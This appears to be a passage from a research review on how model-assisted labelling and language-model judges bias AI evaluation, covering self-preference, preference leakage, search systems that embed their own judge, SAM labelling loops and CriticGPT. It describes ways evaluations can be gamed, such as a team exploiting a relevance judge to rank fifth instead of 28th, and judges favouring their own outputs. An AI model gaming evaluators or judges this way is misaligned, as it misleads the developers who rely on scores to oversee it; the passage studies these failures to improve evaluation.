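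A simple score is the share of a system's words that also appear in the reference. System A scores 91% (10 of 11 words) despite getting the day wrong, while System B's correct translation scores 45% (5 of 11). If a translator who never saw A's draft had written the reference as "The committee postponed its session until Tuesday because of the storm", A would have scored 55% and B 73%.

The post-edited reference reverses the ranking because it keeps A's wording. Checking it for errors would not reveal this, because it is a good translation. Common measures such as BLEU add to A's advantage because they compare sequences of words, and A shares long stretches of text with the reference. A system with similar wording to A, perhaps because it learned from the same data, would also gain.

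The bias matters less if the developer leaves A out of the comparison and none of the other systems resembles A more than the rest do. Editors can also post-edit every system's output separately and count the changes each one needs, which is the idea behind human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER). Each system then gets a reference based on its own wording, so none benefits from the choice of draft, although editors can still miss errors. Several independent references per sentence also help, because they cover more of the acceptable wordings.

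### Questions and rubrics that a model drafts

A language model can also write the questions. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, tested whether this gives the model an advantage. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in Bemba, Aymara, Kurdish and Luo, languages with relatively little training data. Each model then translated all the texts into English. A separate program scored the translations without reference translations, so no model judged its own work.

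The researchers ranked the three translations of each text from 1 to 3. They measured self-bias as a model's average rank on its own texts minus its average rank on the other two models' texts. GPT-4.1 ranked 0.24 places better on its own texts, Gemini 0.12 and Claude 0.09. These modest advantages arose before any model had influenced the scoring. When each model also scored the translations, the advantages grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, and every model ranked itself first.

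The self-bias arose partly because the models reused a few familiar patterns in languages they knew less well. About 22% of Gemini's texts repeated four-word sequences at least ten times, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. Models translated their own repetitive texts better than other models did. In Bemba and Aymara, Xu and colleagues found clearly less self-bias on the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts than on the 50 least varied.

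The models also seem to have avoided texts they would have found hard to translate. When they had to write an English translation along with each text, the texts became easier. Gemini's score on Bemba improved from 8.5 to 2.7 (lower is better), while the other two models improved only slightly. A reviewer who corrected those translations would not remove this advantage, because the harder texts would still be missing.

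The advantage was smaller when the models wrote the texts in English, at most 0.15 places for translations into Bemba and Aymara. Xu and colleagues also had the models write and judge ordinary chatbot prompts, and conclude that self-bias is close to zero in English and Korean. That was true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's self-bias was about as large in English (0.21 places) as in Bemba (0.22). The study had no human rankings for these texts, so it shows that models favoured themselves relative to each other but can't show how far any score was from the truth.

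Rubrics, the lists of criteria for marking open-ended answers, can have similar gaps. Suppose the assistant drafts three criteria for the file-path task, requiring that the function opens files in /safedir, refuses files in /home, and is easy to read. A reviewer might improve the wording of all three without noticing that none covers a neighbouring directory such as /safedir-old. The insecure answer A would then get full marks. A draft can limit what reviewers think to include, as with the policy experts who started from GPT-4's list of topics.

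Users need to know how a benchmark's answers were made to judge how far to trust it. There seems to be no systematic audit of this for language-model benchmarks from 2026, but there is one for dental AI. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examined 44 studies of systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the gold labels came from people reading the same image the system was given, or the study did not make clear where the labels came from. Only eight studies used an independent reference.

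One commercial platform detected 92.3% of the lesions that human readers had identified in the same images, but only 47.9% of those identified in a blinded reading of three-dimensional scans. Other differences between the two evaluations may explain part of this gap. Neither the readers nor the system could find a lesion that the images didn't show, so those misses didn't count as errors in the first test, even if the readers never saw the system's output.

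Alkhattab and Bokhary used Claude Opus 5 to help classify the studies in their own audit, and checked every classification of a reference standard against the relevant sentences in the original paper. The audit records those sentences, so readers can repeat the check.

### When assisted gold labels still rank systems correctly

Wrong gold labels can inflate scores, change rankings or hide errors, and these effects don't always occur together. For yes-or-no questions,

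score = accuracy − g + 2s,

where g is the share of gold labels that are wrong and s is the share of all items on which the model repeats a wrong gold label. A model gains an undeserved point for each wrong label it repeats and loses a deserved point for each one it doesn't. The test therefore overrates a model that repeats more than half of the wrong labels and underrates one that repeats fewer. Kohn and colleagues describe the same pattern in medicine, where an imperfect reference usually makes a test look better if their errors are correlated and worse if they are independent.

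The table compares a model that is 80% accurate with one that is 85% accurate, when 12% of the gold labels are wrong.

| Items on which the 80% model repeats a wrong label | Items on which the 85% model repeats a wrong label | Scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 88% and 93% | Inflated scores, correct ranking |
| 10% | 2% | 88% and 77% | Wrong ranking |
| 6% | 6% | 80% and 85% | Correct scores, correct ranking |

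In the last row, both the scores and the ranking are exactly right, yet each model gets credit for wrong answers on 6% of the items. A developer who reads the failed items to decide what to fix will miss all of these errors.

The ranking is correct if both models repeat wrong labels on the same share of items, or if the better model's lead in accuracy is more than twice the difference between those shares. In the second row, the weaker model's share is 8 percentage points higher, so the better model would need a lead of more than 16 points, but it leads by 5.

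*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* also reports that, in simulations of medical tests, an imperfect reference strongly distorted the difference in accuracy between two tests only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. Real comparisons can come close to meeting this condition. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviews 18 studies of a newer blood marker for infections in newborns. In 10 of them, the older marker used for comparison was also part of the reference diagnosis, which could make the newer marker look worse than it is.

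If all the systems benefit from the overlap, their ranking may stay the same. *Predicting Hungry Bone Syndrome with Interpretable Machine Learning* compared eight models that predict a complication of parathyroid surgery. The models' most important input was a blood marker measured before surgery, and the definition of the complication included the same marker measured afterwards. When the researchers removed the marker from the definition, the models' AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.07, but their ranking didn't change.

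Large differences in quality between models also help keep rankings consistent. In Xu and colleagues' study, Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude differed on which of them was best, but all three ranked the open models Gemma 3, Mistral Large and Qwen3 in the same order on Bemba. None of those open models had written the test.

Model-written labels that rank earlier systems correctly may misrank later ones. Dietz and colleagues point out that researchers usually validate such labels on existing systems, while future systems may make more use of the same models. In their analysis of a search competition, human and model judgments disagreed about which system was better in 18% of pairs after the systems had used the judging model to sort their results, more than twice as often as before.

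Agreement on rankings is also weak evidence that individual labels are correct. Dietz and colleagues cite a study of conversational systems in which several automatic measures ranked the systems exactly as people did, although their correlation with people's individual ratings was as low as 0.12. Such labels could be good enough for choosing between the systems in that study, but not for identifying wrong answers.

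Even a biased test can support a conclusion if the result goes against the bias. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of X-rays for detecting faulty shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The surgeons who made the reference diagnosis had used the X-rays, which should have made the X-rays look more sensitive than they were. The X-rays still missed too many faulty shunts, so the researchers could safely conclude that a normal X-ray doesn't rule out a fault. Similarly, if an assistant scores badly on gold labels that competent reviewers made by correcting its answers, its real accuracy is probably no better.

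## Judges related to the source of the training data

Open-ended answers, such as essays or advice, often have no gold label, so developers commonly use a language model as the judge. The judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. This score can be too high if the tested model learned from data that the judge or a related model wrote, labelled or filtered.

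### Judges that favour their own text

In the simplest case, a model judges its own answers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that leading models of the time preferred their own summaries and could recognize them. When fine-tuning changed how well a model recognized its own text, its self-preference changed too, which suggests that recognition causes some of the preference.

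A model may also prefer its own text because that text is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model compared with a much weaker one could be right to choose its own answer every time, yet early measurements would have counted this as bias. Later studies try to separate bias from real differences in quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Surface*, use gold judgments to estimate the quality of each answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses tasks with verifiable answers and counts self-preference as harmful only when the preferred answer is wrong. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly on items that the judge itself performed badly on, and long reasoning before the verdict reduced it.

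Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured the bias towards a judge's whole model family. Four judges, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, compared answers from all four families to 194 prompts. The Qwen and Yi judges each supported their own family's answers 7.6 percentage points more than the other three judges did. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, compared with 54.4% from the other judges, and the Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, compared with 42.1%. If each judge's support for its own family is instead compared with its average support for the other families, the Qwen judge looks strongly biased (62.0% against 46.0%) and the Yi judge looks neutral (49.7% against 50.1%), because this comparison ignores the other judges' support for the same answers.

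All four judges favoured text from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Controlling for human judgments of quality barely changed the estimate. Text from their own family was also more predictable to the judges, and accounting for this familiarity reduced the family effect by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues do not claim that familiarity caused the effect.

Disguising a text's author only partly remedies self-preference. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) reduced self-preference by replacing a few words with synonyms, but it rose again when they removed differences in style more completely.

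### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that learned from its text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, define this problem using three models. A generator G writes training answers, a student learns from them, and a judge J scores the student's answers. Preference leakage occurs when

E[score from J, given that J is related to G] > E[score from J′, given that J′ is not related to G],

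where E is the average over prompts and the student's answers, and J′ is another judge that is equally good at assessing quality. The extra score comes from features such as style and format, which the student learned from G and which J happens to like.

Li and colleagues distinguish three ways in which G and J can be related:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because a developer made it by fine-tuning the other or trained it on the other's output.
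- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT, and so share much of their design and training data.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers used each set of answers to train a separate copy of Mistral 7B and of Qwen 2.5 14B. They started from versions without instruction training, because that training might already have included another model's answers. The three original models then judged these copies against each other on two standard sets of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

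Suppose a student wins a share p of its comparisons when its own teacher judges, and a share q when the other student's teacher judges. The preference leakage score is (p − q)/(p + q), averaged over the two students. If each teacher gives its own student 62% of the wins and the other student 38%, the score is 24%. A difference in quality between the students can't produce a positive score by itself, because both judges compare the same answers.

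| Teachers, also acting as judges | Leakage score, Mistral students | Leakage score, Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both high-scoring pairs include Gemini. The near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama shows that these two judges didn't favour their own students relative to each other. Their judgments could still differ from people's, because two judges with the same taste would also score zero, even if both overrated both students.

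Li and colleagues then varied the link between judge and training data, using the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| How the judge is related to the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge wrote the answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote the answers | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative wrote the answers | 2.8% |
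| The judge only chose between answers | 5.2% |

In the last row, the researchers first trained the students on human-written answers, then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference labels without a separate reward model. This setup is the closest match to the labelling loop, and its result suggests that preference labels pass on much less of a judge's taste than example answers do. No annotator could overrule the judge in this experiment. In a labelling project, the effect would also depend on how much annotators rely on the assistant.

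The score rose steadily with the share of training answers that came from the related model, with no safe threshold. The smallest student models had the highest scores, perhaps because they mainly learned repeated surface features. Leakage was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and stronger on writing and programming.

Style and format seem to account for part of the effect. When another model rewrote the students' answers to remove their style but keep their meaning, the GPT-4o and Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Unlike the models in Panickssery and colleagues' study, the judges recognized their students' text no better than chance. A small classifier could still identify which of the three teachers had trained a student 82% of the time, so the text did contain traces of the teacher.

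Evidence from real leaderboards is thinner. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 as its judge. Li and colleagues found that it ranked three Vicuna models, which they treat as GPT-4's students, an average of 1.33 places higher than a leaderboard based on human votes did. Three models from one family are too few to show how common such shifts are.

### Search systems that include their judge

A search system can use the judge directly instead of being trained on its judgments. TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, traditionally has people decide which passages are relevant to a query. In a 2024 task, the organizers also used UMBRELA, a tool that prompts a language model to grade each passage. Rankings of 75 systems based on UMBRELA's grades closely matched those based on human labels. Kendall's τ, the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in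 opposite orders, was 0.89. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA could replace fully manual judgments.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, tested what would happen if the systems also used UMBRELA. They re-sorted each system's passages by UMBRELA's grades, then calculated NDCG for the new lists, once with UMBRELA's labels and once with human labels. NDCG gives more credit for relevant passages near the top of a list and divides the total by the total for the best possible order, so a perfect score is 1.

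Twelve of the re-sorted systems scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's labels. By human labels, the same systems scored only 0.68 to 0.72.

Suppose UMBRELA labels only passage X as relevant, while a person labels only passage Y as relevant. A system that sorts by UMBRELA's grades puts X first. If Y comes second, the system's NDCG is 1 by UMBRELA's labels but 0.63 by the person's. Dietz and colleagues compare this to treating the top ten results of BM25, an older keyword-based search method, as the right answers, which would give BM25 a perfect score.

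Re-sorting also made the systems better by human labels, so developers have good reason to build UMBRELA into their systems. Once they do, UMBRELA can no longer measure their quality. After re-sorting, human and model labels disagreed about more than twice as many pairs of systems as before, and among the top five systems τ was −0.40, meaning the rankings disagreed on seven of the ten pairs. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because people had labelled only 27 queries and the best systems' scores were close together.

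One team had already deliberately exploited the weakness by pooling results from 15 simpler systems and ranking them using GPT-4o's judgments. Its entry ranked fifth by UMBRELA's labels but 28th by human labels.

Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested for this bias in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*. They used eight re-rankers, which are models that re-sort a search engine's first results, to judge nine systems: BM25 alone and BM25 followed by each re-ranker. The re-rankers came from three families, and each tended to give the highest scores to itself and others from its family. For example, the smaller and larger RankLLaMA models each ranked themselves first and the other second.

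Judges from two of the families also underrated the third, Rank1, and sometimes scored its results close to those of BM25 alone. On human labels from 2019, BM25 scored 0.25 and the three Rank1 models scored 0.40 to 0.42. Even these scores may be too low for Rank1, because it found many passages that nobody had labelled.

The smaller RankLLaMA model would have passed an ordinary validation test, because its rankings of the systems submitted to TREC from 2019 to 2023 had a τ of 0.79 to 0.89 with the human rankings, using the same measure. A test on those systems would not have shown that the model would rank itself first.

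Dietz and colleagues propose several guardrails. Developers should not use a judging method that may already be part of the system under test. Developers could reserve one model family for judging, or take a majority vote of several judges, excluding any related to the tested system. Competitions could keep the judge and its prompt secret, and developers should document how much language models helped produce their training data.

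These rules depend on knowing how models are related, which developers often don't disclose. Removing judges known to be related also leaves the errors that models from different companies share. A secret judge may not stay secret in practice, since the team that came fifth needed only GPT-4o and a published prompt.

### From a score to the next assistant

A biased score does more harm when developers use it to decide which model to keep. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one a judge scores highest. The versions' real quality has a standard deviation of 2 points. The judge also gives each version an undeserved bonus for familiar style, which varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 point.

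If quality and the style bonus both follow normal distributions, the winning version scores on average 3.44 points above the mean. Of this, 2.75 points are real quality and 0.69 are the style bonus. An unbiased judge would have picked a version averaging 3.08 points of quality above the mean, so the developer loses only about a third of a point and may not notice.

But selection favours the same style in every round, so its effect is like that of learner bias b. If the chosen version becomes the next assistant and the model weight w is 0.8, the averaging model gives a final deviation of 0.69/(1 − 0.8), or 3.4 points. The developer may see scores improve throughout, because most of each gain is real.

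A judge's preferences can also pass through an intermediate model. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the leakage score was nearly as high when a student model of the judge wrote the training answers as when the judge wrote them. The experiment covered only one extra generation, without annotators or selection between versions.

In self-rewarding training, a model's judgments of its own answers become its training labels, with no people in the loop. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had a version of Llama 2 70B write several answers to each prompt and score them itself. They paired the highest- and lowest-scored answers, trained the model on these preference pairs with DPO, and repeated the process with the new model.

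*Self-Rewarding Language Models* used GPT-4, which had not supplied the training scores, as the judge in its main test. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from about 10% before the self-scored rounds to 15% after one and 20% after two. Its agreement with human rankings also rose slightly, from about 79% to 82%. However, its answers more than doubled in length, and model judges tend to favour longer answers. A successor, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu and colleagues, 2024), also had the model assess its own judgments. On the same test, again judged by GPT-4 but corrected for length, the win rate of a Llama 3 8B model rose from about 23% to 39%.

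Self-scoring alone can't explain these gains, because a different company's model did the final scoring. But that judge's preferences may not have been independent of the Llama model's. In Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no preference for their own students relative to each other, so a GPT judge may share some of the preferences that a Llama model reinforces by training on its own judgments. This is only weak evidence, because the experiment used later versions of both models.

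### What agreement with people can show

In a 2023 test, GPT-3.5's relevance labels ranked search systems much as human labels did (τ = 0.86), so a developer might argue that a strong judge agrees with people well enough for these biases not to matter. But Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) warned in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* that models trained on similar web data might make highly correlated judgments. Arena, which runs leaderboards based on human votes, introduced model-based ratings in July 2026 for use while votes accumulate.

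Some recent evidence supports this reply. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models judge 4,000 pairs of answers on which people had already voted. People had a statistically clear preference in 23 pairs of systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each agreed with that preference in 22 of them, although they often disagreed with individual votes. One user's vote is noisy, so a judge can disagree with many votes and still rank systems correctly.

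GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion on only 14 of the 23 pairs, and it matched people's preference on 7. Han and Kim had turned its reasoning off, which may explain the poor result. The larger Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, matched the human ranking less closely than Haiku did. But the votes record what users liked, so the larger models' verdicts may sometimes have been more accurate.

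Flash-Lite agreed with individual votes more than any other judge, but it also favoured its own company's systems most. Compared with people's votes, it overrated Google's systems by 19 points more than other companies' systems on average. This bias may have done little harm to its ranking because people's favourite was a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same bias could change the result if Google's systems were slightly worse than their rivals. Haiku underrated Anthropic's systems, so company ties don't always predict the direction of a judge's bias.

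An agreement rate alone doesn't show whether a judge's errors favour one side. Suppose people prefer a judge's student in 500 comparisons and a rival in another 500, and the judge agrees with people 80% of the time. If its 200 errors are split evenly, the student wins 50% of comparisons, matching people's preferences. If all 200 favour the student, it wins 70%. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) likewise warns that accuracy against human preferences can hide a judge's idiosyncrasies.

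Ranking agreement also depends on which systems are compared. In Clarke and Dietz's data, τ was about 0.85 for the top 60 systems but only 0.51 for the top 20, before any system had been re-sorted. Developers usually need to compare strong systems or successive versions of one model, where the differences are smallest.

Agreement between judges is even weaker evidence. Haiku and Flash-Lite shared their one wrong conclusion, so comparing them would not have revealed it. Han and Kim also cite an analysis by the Arena Team in which twelve models judged 1,460 pairs of answers. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

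A more informative test uses human-labelled comparisons that include the judge's own students, and counts the judge's errors in each direction. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 this way, subtracting the share of the student's wins that GPT-4 wrongly counted as losses from the share of the student's losses that it wrongly counted as wins. The difference was 17.8 points in the student's favour. Telling GPT-4 about the problem in the prompt didn't help, but adjusting its scores using a separate held-out set reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

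## Where model help makes labels better

Meta has run the labelling loop many times for its image models, and the models improved. Its Segment Anything Model (SAM) draws outlines, called masks, around objects in photos. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes how annotators and successive versions of SAM built the training data in three stages.

In the first stage, professional annotators clicked on an object and SAM drew a mask around it in real time. Annotators could click again to include or exclude an area, or correct the mask with a brush and eraser. The team first trained SAM on public datasets, then, once there were enough new masks, retrained it on those alone, six times in all. The average time per mask fell from 34 to 14 seconds. The team also enlarged the network, so the new labels may not explain the whole gain. This stage produced 4.3 million masks.

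In the second stage, software filled in the masks it detected with high confidence, and annotators outlined the remaining objects. These were harder, so the time per mask rose back to 34 seconds. The team retrained SAM five more times and collected another 5.9 million masks.

In the third stage, SAM proposed masks without annotators, using a grid of 1,024 points on each image. Keeping only the confident and stable masks left 1.1 billion on 11 million images, and the final SAM learned only from these. This last step was self-training, but it followed eleven rounds of retraining with annotators involved.

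To check the automatic masks, Mintun and colleagues asked annotators to improve every mask in 500 images, about 50,000 masks in total. They then compared each mask before and after correction using IoU, the area that two masks share divided by the area they cover together. IoU was above 90% for 94% of the masks. For comparison, earlier estimates of the consistency between annotators were 85–91% IoU.

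This audit shares a weakness with any gold label made by correcting a draft. If an annotator overlooks an error, the mask stays the same and its IoU with the original is 100%. The annotators also used SAM itself to make the corrections.

Tests on other people's labels are more convincing. On 23 existing datasets, SAM's accuracy rose with the data from each stage, and training on the automatic masks alone lowered accuracy by only about half a point compared with using all the data. People rated SAM's masks between 7 and 9 out of 10 on average. On the LVIS dataset, a system trained on that dataset's labels matched the gold labels better than SAM did, but people preferred SAM's masks. Mintun and colleagues suspect that the other system had learned the quirks of those labels. The two systems also differed in design, and none of the tests compared SAM with the same model trained on masks drawn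 without SAM's help. The results show that the loop produced a good model, but not that it did better than unassisted labelling would have.

### What SAM 3 leaves to model verifiers

A successor, SAM 3, takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) splits the labelling into three steps. A verifier accepts or rejects each mask the model proposes, then checks whether any matching object still lacks a mask. If one does, an annotator corrects the image by hand.

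At first, people did all three steps. The team then used their verdicts to train two versions of the language model Llama 3.2 to do the checks, and left only the corrections to people. The team retrained SAM 3 thirteen more times on the growing data. The table gives the average time per phrase for images of food and drink. For this test, the team had not trained SAM 3 or the verifiers on that subject.

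| Method | All phrases | Object is in the image | Object is not in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator works from scratch | 90 s | 236 s | 71 s |
| Annotator corrects proposed masks | 86 s | 205 s | 70 s |
| Three steps, all done by people | 50 s | 207 s | 30 s |
| Three steps, models do the checks | 23 s | 152 s | 6 s |

Most of the time saved came from breaking the task into simple questions and using models to answer them. Showing annotators the proposed masks saved only four seconds. In video, annotators who started from the model's proposals took 40% longer than those who started from scratch, but they outlined 9% more objects.

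The verifiers were about as accurate as people when judged against the majority view of the other annotators who had looked at the same proposed masks. They matched that view on 77.7% of masks, compared with 75% for a human annotator, and on 81.1% of the completeness checks, compared with 81.8%. A verifier that had learned to repeat the mistakes most annotators make would also score well on this measure.

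Three annotators drew masks for each item in the main test set without seeing SAM 3's output, although they used the original SAM as a drawing tool. On a combined measure of finding and outlining objects, people scored 72.8 and SAM 3 scored 54.1. In a separate comparison, adding the verifiers raised SAM 3's score from 54.0 to 62.3. The verifiers therefore closed less than half of the gap between SAM 3 and people, even though they matched people on the individual checks. The developers could measure this gap only because they had labels made without SAM 3.

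Carion and colleagues also tested how much the checks matter for training. SAM 3's unchecked masks of food and drink helped a new model only a little. After the verifiers filtered them, they eventually helped almost as much as masks that people had checked and corrected. This worked best when the team mixed in an equal amount of high-quality data on other subjects. Without that data, the gap between the filtered masks and the corrected ones was wider.

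### Errors that annotators can see and fix

Model help works well for outlining objects because the annotator can check each mask against the image. If a mask around a cat includes part of the sofa, anyone can see the mistake and remove it with one click, leaving the rest of the mask unchanged. Annotators should therefore catch a high proportion of mistakes, as they did with typing errors in Beck and colleagues' emissions tables. In SAM's first stage, annotators also chose which object to outline before the model drew anything.

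Some errors in images are less obvious than this. A missing mask is easier to overlook than a badly drawn one. A mask can also fit a glass perfectly when the drink inside isn't the "kefir" named in the phrase. Carion and colleagues report that annotators had to research such specialized terms. Labeling surgical video takes even more expertise. For *SurgSLOT* (2025), a model proposed masks and was retrained on the corrected versions, which a senior surgeon reviewed. One annotator outlined 3 instruments a minute by hand and 26 with the model's help, but these figures don't measure accuracy.

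The design of the task can also stop people from catching errors they could easily see. In SAM's second stage, the team asked annotators to add missing masks, not to check the model's confident ones. In the first stage, the team encouraged annotators to move on if a mask took more than 30 seconds. Mintun and colleagues report that the finished SAM sometimes misses fine structures and adds small stray patches. Hurried annotators might well let such errors through, but the model's design could explain them equally well.

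### Critiques that make bugs easier to see

A good critique can expose a flaw like the one in the file-path example by describing an attack that a programmer can try.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested CriticGPT with contractors from the group that labelled ChatGPT's training data. The contractors first inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then described each bug, so the researchers knew of at least one real error in each program without relying on a model to find it. Contractors also had to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the test harder for the models, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this requirement.

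CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone, and so did ChatGPT when prompted to write critiques. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, but also because they sometimes didn't know a particular software library.

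Other contractors started from a critique by CriticGPT and edited it. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. The edited critiques were more complete than those of people working alone, and about as complete as CriticGPT's. They contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critiques of people working alone, but fewer than CriticGPT's. The contractors therefore contributed mostly by removing false alarms, not by finding bugs the model had missed.

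A critic that makes more claims catches more real bugs and also reports more bugs that don't exist. The researchers could adjust this balance, but they did not know which setting would produce the best training labels.

They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, most of them not about code, that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave only 6% a rating that low.

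This suggests that critiques can expose many errors in existing labels, but the 18-point difference may overstate the benefit. The 24% comes from answers in which CriticGPT had claimed to find a problem, and these may have been worse than average. Without gold labels, we also can't tell how many contractors had found a real flaw and how many had accepted an invented one. In Jain and colleagues' study, both right and wrong verdicts swayed the raters.

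McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the assisted labels because they considered it too expensive. They assumed that labels from people who catch more bugs would produce a better model. They also warn that critics may remove some human biases but add consistent new ones, which could make RLHF worse. For example, a critic that always misses one type of security flaw could have this effect even if it improves the average label.

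### Replacing a demonstration with the model's version

Model help can also improve the example answers that people write for a language model to imitate. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) propose a method for doing this when those people are unreliable. A model first trains on the human-written answers, then writes its own answer to each prompt. An annotator compares the two, and if the annotator prefers the model's answer, it replaces the original in the training data. A new model trains on the revised data, and the process repeats.

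Suppose 60% of the original answers are right and 70% of the model's are. If their errors are independent, exactly one of the two is right for 46% of prompts, and both are wrong for 12%. An annotator who chooses between the two answers, and picks the right one 70% of the time when only one is right, raises the share of right answers in the data from 60% to 74%. But the model learned from the original answers, so it probably shares some of their errors, and the annotator can't correct a prompt by choosing between two wrong answers. If both are wrong for 22% of prompts, the share rises only to 70%, about the same as if the developer had used all the model's answers.

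Ye and colleagues compared their label refinement method with DPO, which uses the same kind of comparison to train the model directly. In four tests covering maths problems, database queries and safe instruction-following, a small model stood in for the unreliable human, writing the original answers and making the comparisons used to train a larger model. Label refinement improved the larger model in all four tests, while DPO helped little or not at all and sometimes made it worse.

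DPO includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The model learned too much from the mistaken comparisons when the penalty was weak, and when it was strong, the model stayed too close to a starting model that had already learned errors from the original answers. Label refinement can make larger changes because it removes some of those errors from the data. DPO worked well when the comparisons were always right, so label refinement's advantage depends on unreliable feedback.

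Ye and colleagues then repeated the test with people who wrote answers and compared them under time pressure. Label refinement again improved the model and did better than DPO. This experiment is closer to the labelling loop than most retraining experiments are, because people's choices determined which of the model's answers it learned from in later rounds.

A program can check the maths answers and database queries, but GPT-4o judged the simulated instruction-following test. Since refinement replaces human text with a model's, some of the gain on that test could come from GPT-4o rating model-written text more highly. Each replacement also lowers the share of human-written answers in the data, so the gains in accuracy may come with a loss of variety.

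### When experts can't improve the answer

As models get better, people may have less to add. HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations, according to *Medmarks* (2026). Physicians wrote the grading criteria for each conversation, and a judge model applies them. OpenAI also had physicians write answers while looking at models' answers. The physicians improved on older models' answers but not on newer models' answers. The knapsack experiment by Sühr and colleagues had a similar result.

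When a physician improves a model's answer, the label combines the physician's knowledge with the model's output. If the physician leaves the answer almost unchanged, the label mainly records their approval. That approval still has value if the physician would have stopped a dangerous answer, even though stopping one in a hundred would barely affect the average score. But an unchanged answer looks the same whether the physician checked it carefully and found nothing to correct or didn't check it at all.

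A model also learns little from its own approved answers, although a weaker model could learn a lot from them. If one of those answers becomes a gold label, the model that wrote it has an advantage on any test that uses it.

The average score could also miss improvements that the grading criteria don't reward. If physicians left out unnecessary detail, for example, the score might not rise even if patients would have preferred the result.

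### Better by what standard

Whether help makes a label better depends on what the label is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles for annotators:

- **Extension:** annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves.
- **Evidence:** annotators provide independent evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers.
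- **Authority:** annotators decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the wider population. Their decision counts because of who they are, not because it matches a correct answer.

The table applies this distinction to assisted labels, with the two kinds of evidence in separate rows.

| Purpose of the label | What makes it better | Help that improves it | Help that damages it |
|---|---|---|---|
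| Extend the designers' judgment | It is closer to what the designers would decide | Quoting the relevant policy | Misreading the policy |
| Give evidence about a fact | It is more likely to be true | Pointing out an error the annotator can check | A wrong verdict that the annotator copies |
| Give evidence about a community's views | The labels together reflect its mix of views | Explaining an unclear question | Suggesting an answer |
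| Exercise authority | It is the annotator's own informed decision | Supplying relevant facts | Replacing the annotator's preference |

Suppose annotators choose between two replies to someone whose father has just died. Reply A is warmer than reply B but gives the wrong deadline for registering the death. If the assistant points out the wrong deadline, it corrects a factual mistake and improves the label in any of the three roles. If it adds that B's restrained tone is "more appropriate", and the annotator goes along with it, the label no longer records the annotator's own preference. That makes the label worse if the developer wants to know what people prefer or to let them decide. But if the developer only wants annotators to apply its style guide, and the guide asks for restraint, the same remark improves the label.

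The best results for model help come from tasks with a largely factual standard, such as whether a mask fits an object or a program has a bug. They provide little evidence about help with questions of taste. Even outlining objects involves some interpretation, since people disagree about what fits a phrase like "large circular shape". Carion and colleagues kept all three annotators' masks for their main test set and scored the model against whichever one it matched best.

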